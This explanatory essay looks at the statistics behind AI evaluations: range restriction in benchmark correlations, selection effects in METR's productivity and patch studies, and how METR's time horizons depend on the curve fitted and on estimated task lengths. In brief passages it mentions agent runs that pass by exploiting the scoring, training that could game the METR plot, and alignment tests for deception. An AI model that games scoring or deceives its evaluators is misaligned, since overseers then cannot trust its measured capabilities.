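Maintainers accepted the AI's work 50 percent as often as human work, and this comparison needs no further assumptions. Reading the 50 percent as the share of AI patches good enough to merge requires assuming a sensitivity of .68 and a specificity of 1 in the earlier grader correction. With perfect specificity, that correction reduces to the observed rate divided by sensitivity.

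So the division is right only if maintainers never accept a bad patch and reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. Reviewers who wrongly reject a third of good patches probably accept some bad ones too. If they accept a tenth of bad patches, the true rate is .24/.58, or 41 percent instead of 50. If they accept no bad patches, the true rate is 43 percent if they accept 80 percent of good AI patches, and 57 percent if they accept only 60 percent.

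The division also treats every rejection of a human patch as a mistake. Some of those patches may fall short of the projects' current standards, in which case maintainers make fewer mistakes than the 68 percent implies and the division inflates the AI score. On the other hand, METR noted that reviewers might have recognized human patches that their projects had already merged, which would raise the human acceptance rate and make the AI models look worse by comparison. Good AI patches may also be closer to borderline than human patches that had already been through review, and inconsistent reviewers would then reject the AI patches more often.

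METR could test some of this by having several maintainers review the same patches independently. Their agreement would show how much of the 32 percent rejection rate comes from inconsistency, much as agreement between supervisors shows how reliable performance ratings are. It would not show whether the maintainers' shared standard has changed since the projects accepted the original patches.

METR did not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and METR thought better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers rejected some patches for code style or project conventions, and others because they broke other code or did not solve the original problem. They also reviewed the patches without the projects' usual automatic checks, and the patches addressed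 old problems and came from a single agent setup.

The study's evidence about progress over time is weaker than its evidence about the gap. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1).

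## What do results show when the models, tasks or people tested are a selected group?

Two benchmarks can correlate at .90 across a wide range of AI models and still often disagree about which of two leading models is better. For example, if scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models and the correlation is .90, predictions of benchmark B from benchmark A are typically off by 8.7 points. Among the leading models alone, scores on A might have a standard deviation of only 6 points. If a one-point difference on A still predicts a .9-point difference on B, and the typical error is still 8.7 points, the correlation falls to .53 because the differences on A are now too small to explain much of the variation on B.

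This is direct range restriction, calculated by reversing the formula psychologists use to correct hiring studies. The last column of the table uses Dunlap's formula.

| Spread on A, compared with all models | Correlation between A and B | Chance that the better of two models on A is also better on B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | .90 | 86% |
| 50% | .72 | 76% |
| 30% | .53 | 68% |
| 20% | .38 | 62% |
| 10% | .20 | 56% |

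Hiring researchers have data on a narrow group, the workers, and want an estimate for a wider one, the applicants. AI evaluators usually have the reverse problem. Published correlations tend to come from a wide set of models, but a company choosing between three similar frontier models (the most capable available) needs the correlation among models like those. For that company, .90 would overstate how well A predicts B. It would be about right for someone deciding whether to replace a small, old model with a current one.

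### Do benchmarks agree about similar models?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of .73 between pairs of benchmarks. A rank correlation compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores. The median was .79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and .68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch cautioned that these values depend substantially on the range of models. METR's time horizon results, which estimate how long a task AI agents can complete, run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

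Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, using results up to January 2024 from more than 40 benchmarks. The models they studied are now long out of date. They drew some groups of models at random and others from neighboring places in the rankings. Benchmarks agreed less about the neighbors, especially in small groups. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was just under .5 among the weakest models, below .2 in the middle and around .3 among the strongest, so agreement did not fall steadily toward the top. Tau ran about .2 lower than the ordinary correlation in their data.

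Some of this disagreement is noise. If a benchmark can't reliably order its top three models, we can't expect another benchmark to order them the same way. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found a similar pattern within single benchmarks, where a small sample of the questions agreed with the full set more often when the models' scores were further apart.

Perlitz and colleagues recommended testing agreement on at least ten models, sampled at random from the full range, and also reporting it for small groups of neighboring models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which compares ways of measuring how persuasive models are, follows the advice on number and range. Its 15 models run from Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, to GPT-5.6-Sol. This range is sensible for testing whether the methods agree at all, but one correlation across the whole set would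 be little evidence of whether they agree on two models as close as Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, both in the set. Fifteen models are few even for the broader question, since the estimated correlation would have a standard error of about .27 if the true correlation were zero.

More recent scores show that a fairly high correlation across many models can be little help in predicting how the best ones differ. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collected results for 34 models that ten developers released between June 2024 and March 2026. The developers reported most of the scores themselves. Across all 34 models, SWE-bench Verified scores correlated .72 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The five best coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, but their science scores differed by as much as 9.1 points.

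Even the 1.3 points may be mostly chance. A score of 80 percent on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points if we treat the tasks as a random sample of possible tasks. Comparing models on the same tasks reduces the error somewhat, but those five could easily rank differently on another 500 tasks.

### When does a regression slope hold up better?

A regression slope is the expected difference in one score for each point of difference in another. In the example with benchmarks A and B, selecting on A leaves the slope at .9 while the correlation drops from .90 to .53. If an evaluator reports the slope and the typical error around it, readers can therefore apply both to their own shortlist.

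Amin's regression has a slope of .513 GPQA points per SWE-bench point and a typical error of 8.2 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a model that leads another by 30 points on SWE-bench has a 91 percent chance of also leading on GPQA. The chance falls to 59 percent for a 5-point lead and 52 percent for a 1.3-point lead. A reader can't calculate these probabilities from the correlation of .72 alone.

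Selection leaves the slope unchanged only if it depends on the predictor and the relationship is a straight line. Suppose a company selects on the outcome by shortlisting models that did similarly well in its own trials, then tests whether a benchmark predicts the trial results. If that selection cuts the spread of trial results to 30 percent, a correlation of .90 again falls to .53, but now the slope also falls, from .90 to .31 when both scores start with the same standard deviation. Benchmarks with a ceiling are also a problem, because the line flattens as models approach a perfect score.

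Selection on a third variable can reverse the correlation between two measures. *BenchScope* (2026) examined two benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models: MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning about stories. Their correlation was about .5 across a wide range of model sizes. It was −.64 in a subset of 188 models and −.68 among the 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

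The mix of model sizes explains most of this reversal. Larger models do better on both tests, which hides the tendency of similar-sized models to be good at one or the other. For example, if each score correlates .80 with size, an overall correlation of .50 becomes −.39 among models of equal size. A buyer who can only run models of a certain size needs the negative figure. Selecting on either benchmark alone could not have caused the reversal, because direct restriction weakens a correlation without changing its sign.

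### How much of the general factor is size and date?

Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They summarize this pattern with a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of what the tests share. Language models show the pattern too. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) found an average correlation of .73 between 12 tests across 591 models, and that the general factor from those tests correlated about .6 with the number of parameters.

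Strong correlations between benchmark scores have continued to appear in wide samples. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explains 75 percent of the variance in scores on ten benchmarks across 156 models. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* reports uniformly high correlations between scores on 89 benchmarks across 32 models, although the benchmarks' questions overlapped only moderately in meaning.

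A sample that includes both very small and very large models will produce a strong general factor even if models of the same size have quite different strengths. Kearns (2026) argued in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor on the Open LLM Leaderboard is largely a proxy for model size. Zhu reports that removing the effect of size from those scores lowered the average correlation from .64 to .48.

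Developers rarely publish the sizes of frontier models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead of size. The main analysis used the 96 entries in a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The general factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the variance the benchmarks shared before the adjustment and 59.6 percent after it. The 95 percent interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, which includes zero, so the data don't establish that adjusting for date lowers the factor's share. Newer models do score higher on the factor, and release date accounts for about half the variation in those scores.

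In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found a drop of similar size in 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. Removing the trend over time reduced the variance explained by the main dimension from 90 percent to 77 percent. In both studies the adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are better. The adjusted figure is more relevant for choosing between models of the same age, while the unadjusted one describes the history of the field.

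Krakauer also split the models by period. On four benchmarks, the main dimension's share of the variance fell from 92 percent among models released from March 2023 to March 2024 to 64 percent among those released from September 2024 onward. Krakauer suggests that models became more specialized when developers began training them to reason at length. But the later group contains only four models, and by then scores on several of the benchmarks were close to the maximum. When scores bunch together, noise and small differences make up more of the variance, so the share could fall without any change in how the abilities are related.

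Specialization does appear in other data. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main dimension accounts for about half the variance in scores. A second, borderline significant dimension separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest, because they were stronger at working as agents and weaker at vision and mathematics. Epoch took this as slight evidence that models are good at many things because developers work on many things, rather than because one underlying ability improves them all. Both explanations predict high correlations between benchmarks across a wide range of models, but they differ on what happens when a developer neglects an area. A buyer comparing two frontier models would notice any resulting weakness sooner than someone looking at ten years of scores.

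### Do safety benchmarks only measure capability?

The range of models also matters to a well-known criticism of safety testing. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, computed a general capability score for 26 chat models and correlated it with their scores on safety benchmarks. They concluded that around half of the benchmarks largely tracked capability, which would let a developer present a more capable model as a safer one. The table gives some of their rank correlations, with benchmarks scored so that higher means safer.

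| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | .82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | .81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | .79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | .33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −.67 |
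| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −.88 |

The models, all now old, ranged from Qwen-1.5 with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B. A correlation of .82 across such a wide range is good evidence that a developer could raise its ETHICS score just by building a larger model, but weak evidence that the benchmark is useless for comparing two frontier models. If frontier models' capability scores had 30 percent of the original spread and nothing else changed, the correlation would be about .39. Most of the remaining differences in ETHICS scores would then have other causes, which might be moral knowledge or only noise and the wording of the questions.

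Ren and colleagues recommended that developers of new safety benchmarks report how strongly scores correlate with capability. This would be more useful if developers reported two correlations, one for a wide set of models and one for models of similar capability, because the relationship may have changed since 2024 in ways that no formula can predict.

### Models from the same family are not independent cases

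The usual margin of error for a correlation assumes that each model adds separate evidence. But models often share a developer, training data and design, and a leaderboard may list the same model several times with different amounts of reasoning. For a correlation of .70 across 30 entries, the 95 percent interval runs from about .45 to .85 if the entries are independent, but from about −.26 to .96 if they are six models, each listed at five settings with almost identical scores.

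Duplicates can also change the estimate itself. When Zhu kept one entry per model, the main sample shrank only from 96 entries to 89, but the general factor's share rose from 74.5 to 90.2 percent. The effect was smaller in *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026), which grouped 148 frontier models into 96 families by name and kept the best of each. This reduced the estimated number of separate dimensions in their scores from 4.80 to 4.33.

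Names are only a rough guide to which models are related, so an analyst who sorts models by name may count similar ones as independent cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that two models were more likely to make the same mistakes if they came from the same developer, used the same architecture or were of similar size. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and the companies had not publicly stated any direct relationship between them.

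Testing models from the same family can also make benchmarks look more closely related. In Amin's data, coding and science scores correlated above .87 within each developer that had at least four models, compared with .72 overall. Successive releases from one company usually improve on both, so the two scores will nearly always correlate strongly across a handful of releases. The slopes relating the two scores ranged from .23 to 1.15 within developers, so one company's pattern may not hold for another.

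A better check is to leave out all of one developer's models, fit the line to the other developers' models and use it to predict the ones left out. Amin did this for the four developers with enough models. The science predictions were off by 9.2 points on average, ranging from 6.5 for OpenAI's models to 12.4 for Anthropic's.

### Released models have already passed the tests

Alignment tests, which look for behavior such as deception, produce the kind of selection that psychologists worry about in hiring. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Because the public never used the model, nobody can compare its test results with its behavior in ordinary use.

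Suppose a developer's alignment test correlates .60 with good behavior in use across all the models the developer might release. If the developer releases only the higher-scoring half, the correlation among released models is .41. If it rejects only the lowest-scoring tenth, the correlation is .53. An outsider who studies only released models will underestimate how well the test predicts behavior, and might wrongly conclude that it is hardly worth running.

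The range restriction formula could reverse this if developers published the spread of test scores among all their candidate models, including the ones they held back. A single shelved model shows that selection happens, but not how strong it is. Developers also weigh cost, speed and capability when deciding what to release, so part of the selection is indirect. A developer may also respond to a bad result by retraining the model until it passes. If retraining improves the test score more than the behavior, the slope between them changes, and the correction would give the wrong answer no matter how good the data on spread were.

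### Tasks that developers kept out of METR's experiment

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized experiment in which experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. It started a larger one that August, with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. Developers listed the work they planned to do, and chance decided whether they could use AI for each task. METR (2026) gave these results, where a negative number means that AI saved time:

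| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later results unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of the developers who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided including tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people further.

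Random assignment makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable, but it doesn't correct for tasks that were never submitted. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI saves 5 percent of the time on 70 of them and 50 percent on the other 30, so the average saving is 18.5 percent. If the developer withholds half of the 30, the measured saving will be about 13 percent. If the developer withholds all 30, it will be 5 percent. No range restriction formula can undo this selection, because it depends on the size of the effect under study and so shifts the average itself.

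METR concluded that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time saved, and that the data are only very weak evidence of how much more AI speeds developers up now than in early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, describing the data as a sign of material acceleration. Both of the later intervals include the possibility of no effect, so that claim depends partly on the bias making the estimates too low. This is plausible, but it requires developers to know which tasks AI will speed up, and METR's first study found that developers' estimates of their own speedup were quite unreliable.

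The experiment had other problems that random assignment could not prevent. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task took.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speedup of about 20 percent. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favored a high figure and did not present the result as a best guess.

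METR is considering several new study designs. Giving developers a fixed set of tasks would stop them from choosing which ones to submit, though the tasks might then differ from their usual work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also reduce this selection, but it would drive away even more of the developers who least want to work without AI. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade some of them to stay.

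## How much of an AI time horizon comes from the statistical model?

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it expects an AI agent to succeed with a stated probability. In early 2026, METR put the 50 percent time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest model it had measured, at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 percent interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. None of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours, so the top of that interval is more than twice the length of anything the model attempted. METR calculated it by fitting a curve to the model's results and extending the curve past the data.

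The hours in a 12-hour horizon describe how long a person would need for the tasks, not how long the model can work alone. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

### From test runs to a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can score automatically. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a suite of 228 such tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second. The newsletter Understanding AI describes one that takes about eight hours, in which a programmer writes custom graphics-processor code for a trading program while keeping all its functions.

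METR pays skilled professionals to make timed attempts at the tasks, typically about four people per task. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six to eight times, and reviewers check for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100 percent success on very short tasks toward zero on very long ones. Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight. With task length measured in doublings, the curve is:

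log-odds of success = slope × log₂(50% horizon / task length)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When a task is exactly as long as the 50 percent horizon, the logarithm is zero and the odds are even. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by the slope. At 80 percent success the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are 1.386, which gives:

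80% horizon = 50% horizon / 2^(1.386 / slope)

If an AI model has a 50 percent horizon of 8 hours and the slope is 0.6, its 80 percent horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter, or about 1.6 hours. With a slope of 1.0, the 80 percent horizon is 1.4 doublings shorter, or about 3.1 hours.

| Task length | Predicted success, slope 0.6 | Predicted success, slope 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 86% | 95% |
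| 4 hours | 65% | 73% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% | 27% |
| 32 hours | 23% | 12% |

These two models have the same 50 percent horizon, but the one with the steeper slope fails a third as often on one-hour tasks. METR calculates the 50 and 80 percent horizons from a single curve with two adjustable values, so they are not separate measurements. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's creators, pointed out in a note for METR that improving on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80 percent horizon.

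At its 50 percent horizon, a model tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same tendency across 26 AI models. A model's attempts at a task all had the same result 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent if the attempts had been independent. Eight attempts at one task are therefore much weaker evidence than one attempt at each of eight tasks. METR allows for this in its confidence intervals by resampling task families, then tasks, then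 attempts.

### How long does a task take a person?

METR estimates a task's length using only the times of people who succeeded. Suppose four programmers attempt a task. Two finish, in 4 hours and 9 hours, and the other two give up after 10. METR would record a length of 6 hours, the geometric mean of 4 and 9, although half of the programmers had not finished after 10. Leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, which lowers the AI's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

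Kwa agreed about the direction of the effect, but said METR had left out the failures because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would also make task times about 25 percent longer.

Other features of the method make the horizon look longer. METR's contractors take longer than the best engineers would, and they start each task without knowing the project. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. The same AI should match fewer hours of work by staff who know their own code well.

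Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. For the others, a researcher estimated the length, sometimes after consulting an expert. Where METR had both an estimate and measured times, about 80 percent of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could plausibly take 4.

When task lengths contain random errors, a task whose length someone guessed too high is more likely to end up among the longest, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than listed. This inflates the 50 percent horizons of models strong enough to solve them. To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to lengths with no noise. This lowered the estimate of Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes. METR treats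 this as a rough guide, since the added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

### Why the curve matters most for the strongest models

Suppose a model succeeds on 70 percent of three-hour tasks, and the suite has too few longer tasks to show where its success rate drops to half. A curve with a slope of 0.8 puts the 50 percent horizon at about 6 hours, and one with a slope of 0.4 puts it at about 13. The slope makes little difference for a weaker model with a half-hour horizon, because the suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than that.

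For the strongest models, the slope of the fitted logistic curve depends heavily on easy tasks, which these models occasionally fail. A curve that predicts near-certain success on a task fits very badly if the model fails it, so the fitting procedure flattens the curve to give such failures a higher probability. The flatter curve reaches an 80 percent chance of success at a shorter task length and a 50 percent chance at a longer one.

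METR demonstrated the problem by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours.

With the real data, the 80 percent horizon was only about a tenth of the 50 percent horizon, which implies a slope of about 0.4. On that curve, Opus 4.6 would succeed on more than a third of 30-hour tasks. The suite had no tasks long enough to show where Opus 4.6 would nearly always fail.

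METR also found a mistake that had flattened all its curves. Its fitting procedure included regularization, in this case a penalty on steep slopes. The penalty raised the 50 percent horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. METR removed the penalty's effect in March 2026 and then published an analysis of other reasonable changes. The table gives METR's estimates for recent models.

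| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the slope penalty | Falls by up to 20% | Generally rises |
| Use a different curve | Falls by up to 35% | Rises by up to 100% |
| Leave out published tasks | Falls by 40% for Opus 4.6, usually changes by 5–10% for others | Falls for most |
| Treat all tasks over 8 hours as 8 hours | Falls by 10–15% | Changes less |
| Adjust for noise in task lengths | Falls by about 30% (possibly 0–60%) | Rises by about 20% (possibly 0–50%) |

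The alternative curves included some that always allow a small chance of failure on easy tasks and some that assume no particular shape. METR compared them by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best. METR's figures imply that this curve gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 8.4 hours instead of 12.

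The result for published tasks depends on very few of them. METR had made 34 of the 228 tasks public, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. On four of those five, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100 percent of its attempts, up from 0 to 50 percent for the previous model, Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR found no sign of memorized answers and suspected that the model was simply good at optimization problems. If so, an estimate that leaves these tasks out misses some of the model's real ability, but the change in the estimate still shows how much a few tasks can affect it.

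The reductions in the table overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total. After METR adjusted for noise, the different curves gave similar horizons for Opus 4.6, between 6.8 and 7.9 hours. When METR also left out the public tasks, the curves gave between 5.2 and 5.6 hours, which is less than half the headline figure and close to the lower end of the published interval. METR thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve, and that it often moves a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

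### How does this compare with Hunter's correction?

Hunter did not know how widely applicants' test scores varied, so he substituted the spread among workers in all jobs. METR does not know how long most of its long tasks take people, or how often a model would succeed on tasks longer than any in the suite. It uses researchers' estimates for the task times and the shape of a curve for the success rates. Both methods produce a definite number even if their assumptions are poor, and those assumptions affect the result most where data are scarcest.

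The direction of the error is less clear for METR than for Hunter. Hunter's correction could only raise validity estimates, but METR's doubtful choices do not all favor the AI. Some, such as ignoring failed human attempts, lower the measured horizons, and others lower the 80 percent horizon while raising the 50 percent one.

METR also reported how much its assumptions affected the results, and released data and code that let outsiders repeat the calculation. It can still build longer tasks and time more people on them, but nobody can now test the applicants missing from Hunter's data.

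### Is the growth rate more reliable than the level?

Kwa argued that the method's most important result is the long-run growth rate, one doubling every six or seven months, rather than any particular model's horizon. An error that changes all task lengths by the same factor does not affect the growth rate. If horizons appear to rise from 1 hour to 12 hours in a year, they double every 102 days. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, horizons rose from 30 minutes to 6 hours, and the doubling time is the same.

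An error that grows with task length does change the doubling time. If the 1-hour figure is right but the 12-hour figure should be 7.2 hours, the doubling time becomes 128 days. Such an error is plausible because most of the long tasks have estimated lengths. Kwa credited a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that METR could therefore be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

METR's change of task suite in January 2026 shows how new tasks affect both the level and the trend of time horizons. The figures below are in minutes, with 95 percent intervals in brackets, and predate the correction to the slope penalty.

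| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had also increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which made the interval for Opus 4.5 much narrower and reduced the uncertainty directly, as choosing a different curve could not have done.

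ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of an independent reanalysis. The horizons were much less stable, since a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger programmers. If it had, the hard tasks would look shorter than they are, and the estimated growth rate would be too low.

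*how to game the metr plot* (2025) also doubted the recent figures, because the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the best models' horizons then fell. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even without intending to. One reader replied that the growth trend also rests on six years of earlier models and on similar trends in other data. That supports the trend, but not the ranking of two recent models. METR's later test without public tasks does not fully answer the criticism, since a developer could know the topic of a task whose text was private.

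*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* takes the opposite view. Because people also fail long tasks, it compares the AI's success rate with theirs instead of with a fixed 50 percent. The length of the longest task at which the AI is more reliable than the human testers doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50 percent horizon over the same period. The comparison is attractive because employers also have to accept human failures. But if METR's testers often failed for irrelevant reasons, as Kwa said, their success rate on long tasks understates what committed employees would achieve, and the comparison shows the AI overtaking people too early.

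### Does human time measure difficulty for an AI?

The method assumes that tasks become steadily harder for an AI with each doubling of the time they take a human. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating the relationship from the data instead. Difficulty rose with human time overall, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The fall in GPT-4's horizon from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes is also smaller than it looks, because tasks of those lengths differ little in difficulty.

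Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted held-out results better than the logistic curve did. The estimates changed most for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the two fits were nearly the same. This need not contradict METR's finding that the choice of curve matters most for those models, because the logistic curve in Nguyen and Fithian's comparison already used a shared slope. Sharing the slope causes the largest change for Opus 4.6, from 12 hours to about 8.4.

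They also estimated each AI's general ability on the suite without converting it into human time. Plotted on a suitable scale, these estimates almost exactly reproduced METR's chart. Much of the upward trend therefore reflects rising ability across the whole suite. Converting that ability into minutes and hours requires assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time.

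Lewis (2026) objects more broadly, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree is on a thermometer. Progress can't be called exponential without such a scale. The flat region is a clear example of this problem. METR's chart can still support the narrower claim that models now complete tasks that take people much longer. Kwa likewise warned that doubling the time horizon does not double how much work people can automate.

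The time a task takes people predicts AI success much less well for some other kinds of work. METR found only a weak relationship for video-understanding tasks, and horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. OpenAI found that the price of freelance programming jobs, which should roughly track the hours they take, did not correlate with a model's success rate. Even for software, METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and maintainers rejected many patches that had passed automatic tests. A 12-hour horizon on this suite therefore does not show that a model can do office work that takes people 12 hours.

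### What happens when models outgrow the suite?

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The interval for Opus 4.6 had already extended far past that limit. A month later, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. The results fit the existing trend, but they would also have fit a considerably stronger model. METR judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, and said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident.

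METR needed harder tasks to solve this problem, since changing the curve would not have solved it. In November it published results from a new suite in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found continued exponential improvement in some abilities. Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 came closer to an acceptable standard than models had a year earlier.

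The longer tasks reduce the need to extend a curve past the data, but they make human time hard to measure again. Paying several people to spend weeks on the same task is expensive, and more of them will give up. Nguyen and Fithian had also warned in October that difficulty might not keep rising at the same rate on longer tasks. Another flat region in the difficulty curve would make a small improvement in ability look like a large jump in the time horizon, and a steep region would make real progress look like a slowdown.

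## Which ways of combining results raise a headline capability figure?

METR gives an AI agent six to eight attempts at each task and uses its average success rate. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded would give a higher headline figure from the same runs. The figure can also rise if a developer reports only the best of several scores, or if an analyst averages each model's scores over a different set of tests. These choices can inflate a score without any correction for error, even when the grader is perfect.

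### At least one success in five attempts

If an agent has a 20 percent chance of success on every task and its attempts are independent, it fails five attempts in a row with probability .8⁵, or 33 percent, so it succeeds at least once 67 percent of the time. In METR's data, however, a model's attempts at one task mostly had the same result, and in that case repetition helps much less. The table shows three ways an agent could average 20 percent per attempt.

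| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on every task | 67% | 0.03% |
| 40% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 46% | 0.5% |
| 100% on a fifth of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% |

An evaluator who has run each task only once can't tell which row applies.

The chance of at least one success is useful to a user who can recognize a success easily and reliably. A mathematician looking for a formal proof can have software check every attempt and keep one that passes. If the user stops at the first success or after five attempts, the agent with a 20 percent chance on every task makes 3.4 attempts on average. A company that wants an agent to do the same routine job every day without supervision cares more about the chance that all five attempts succeed.

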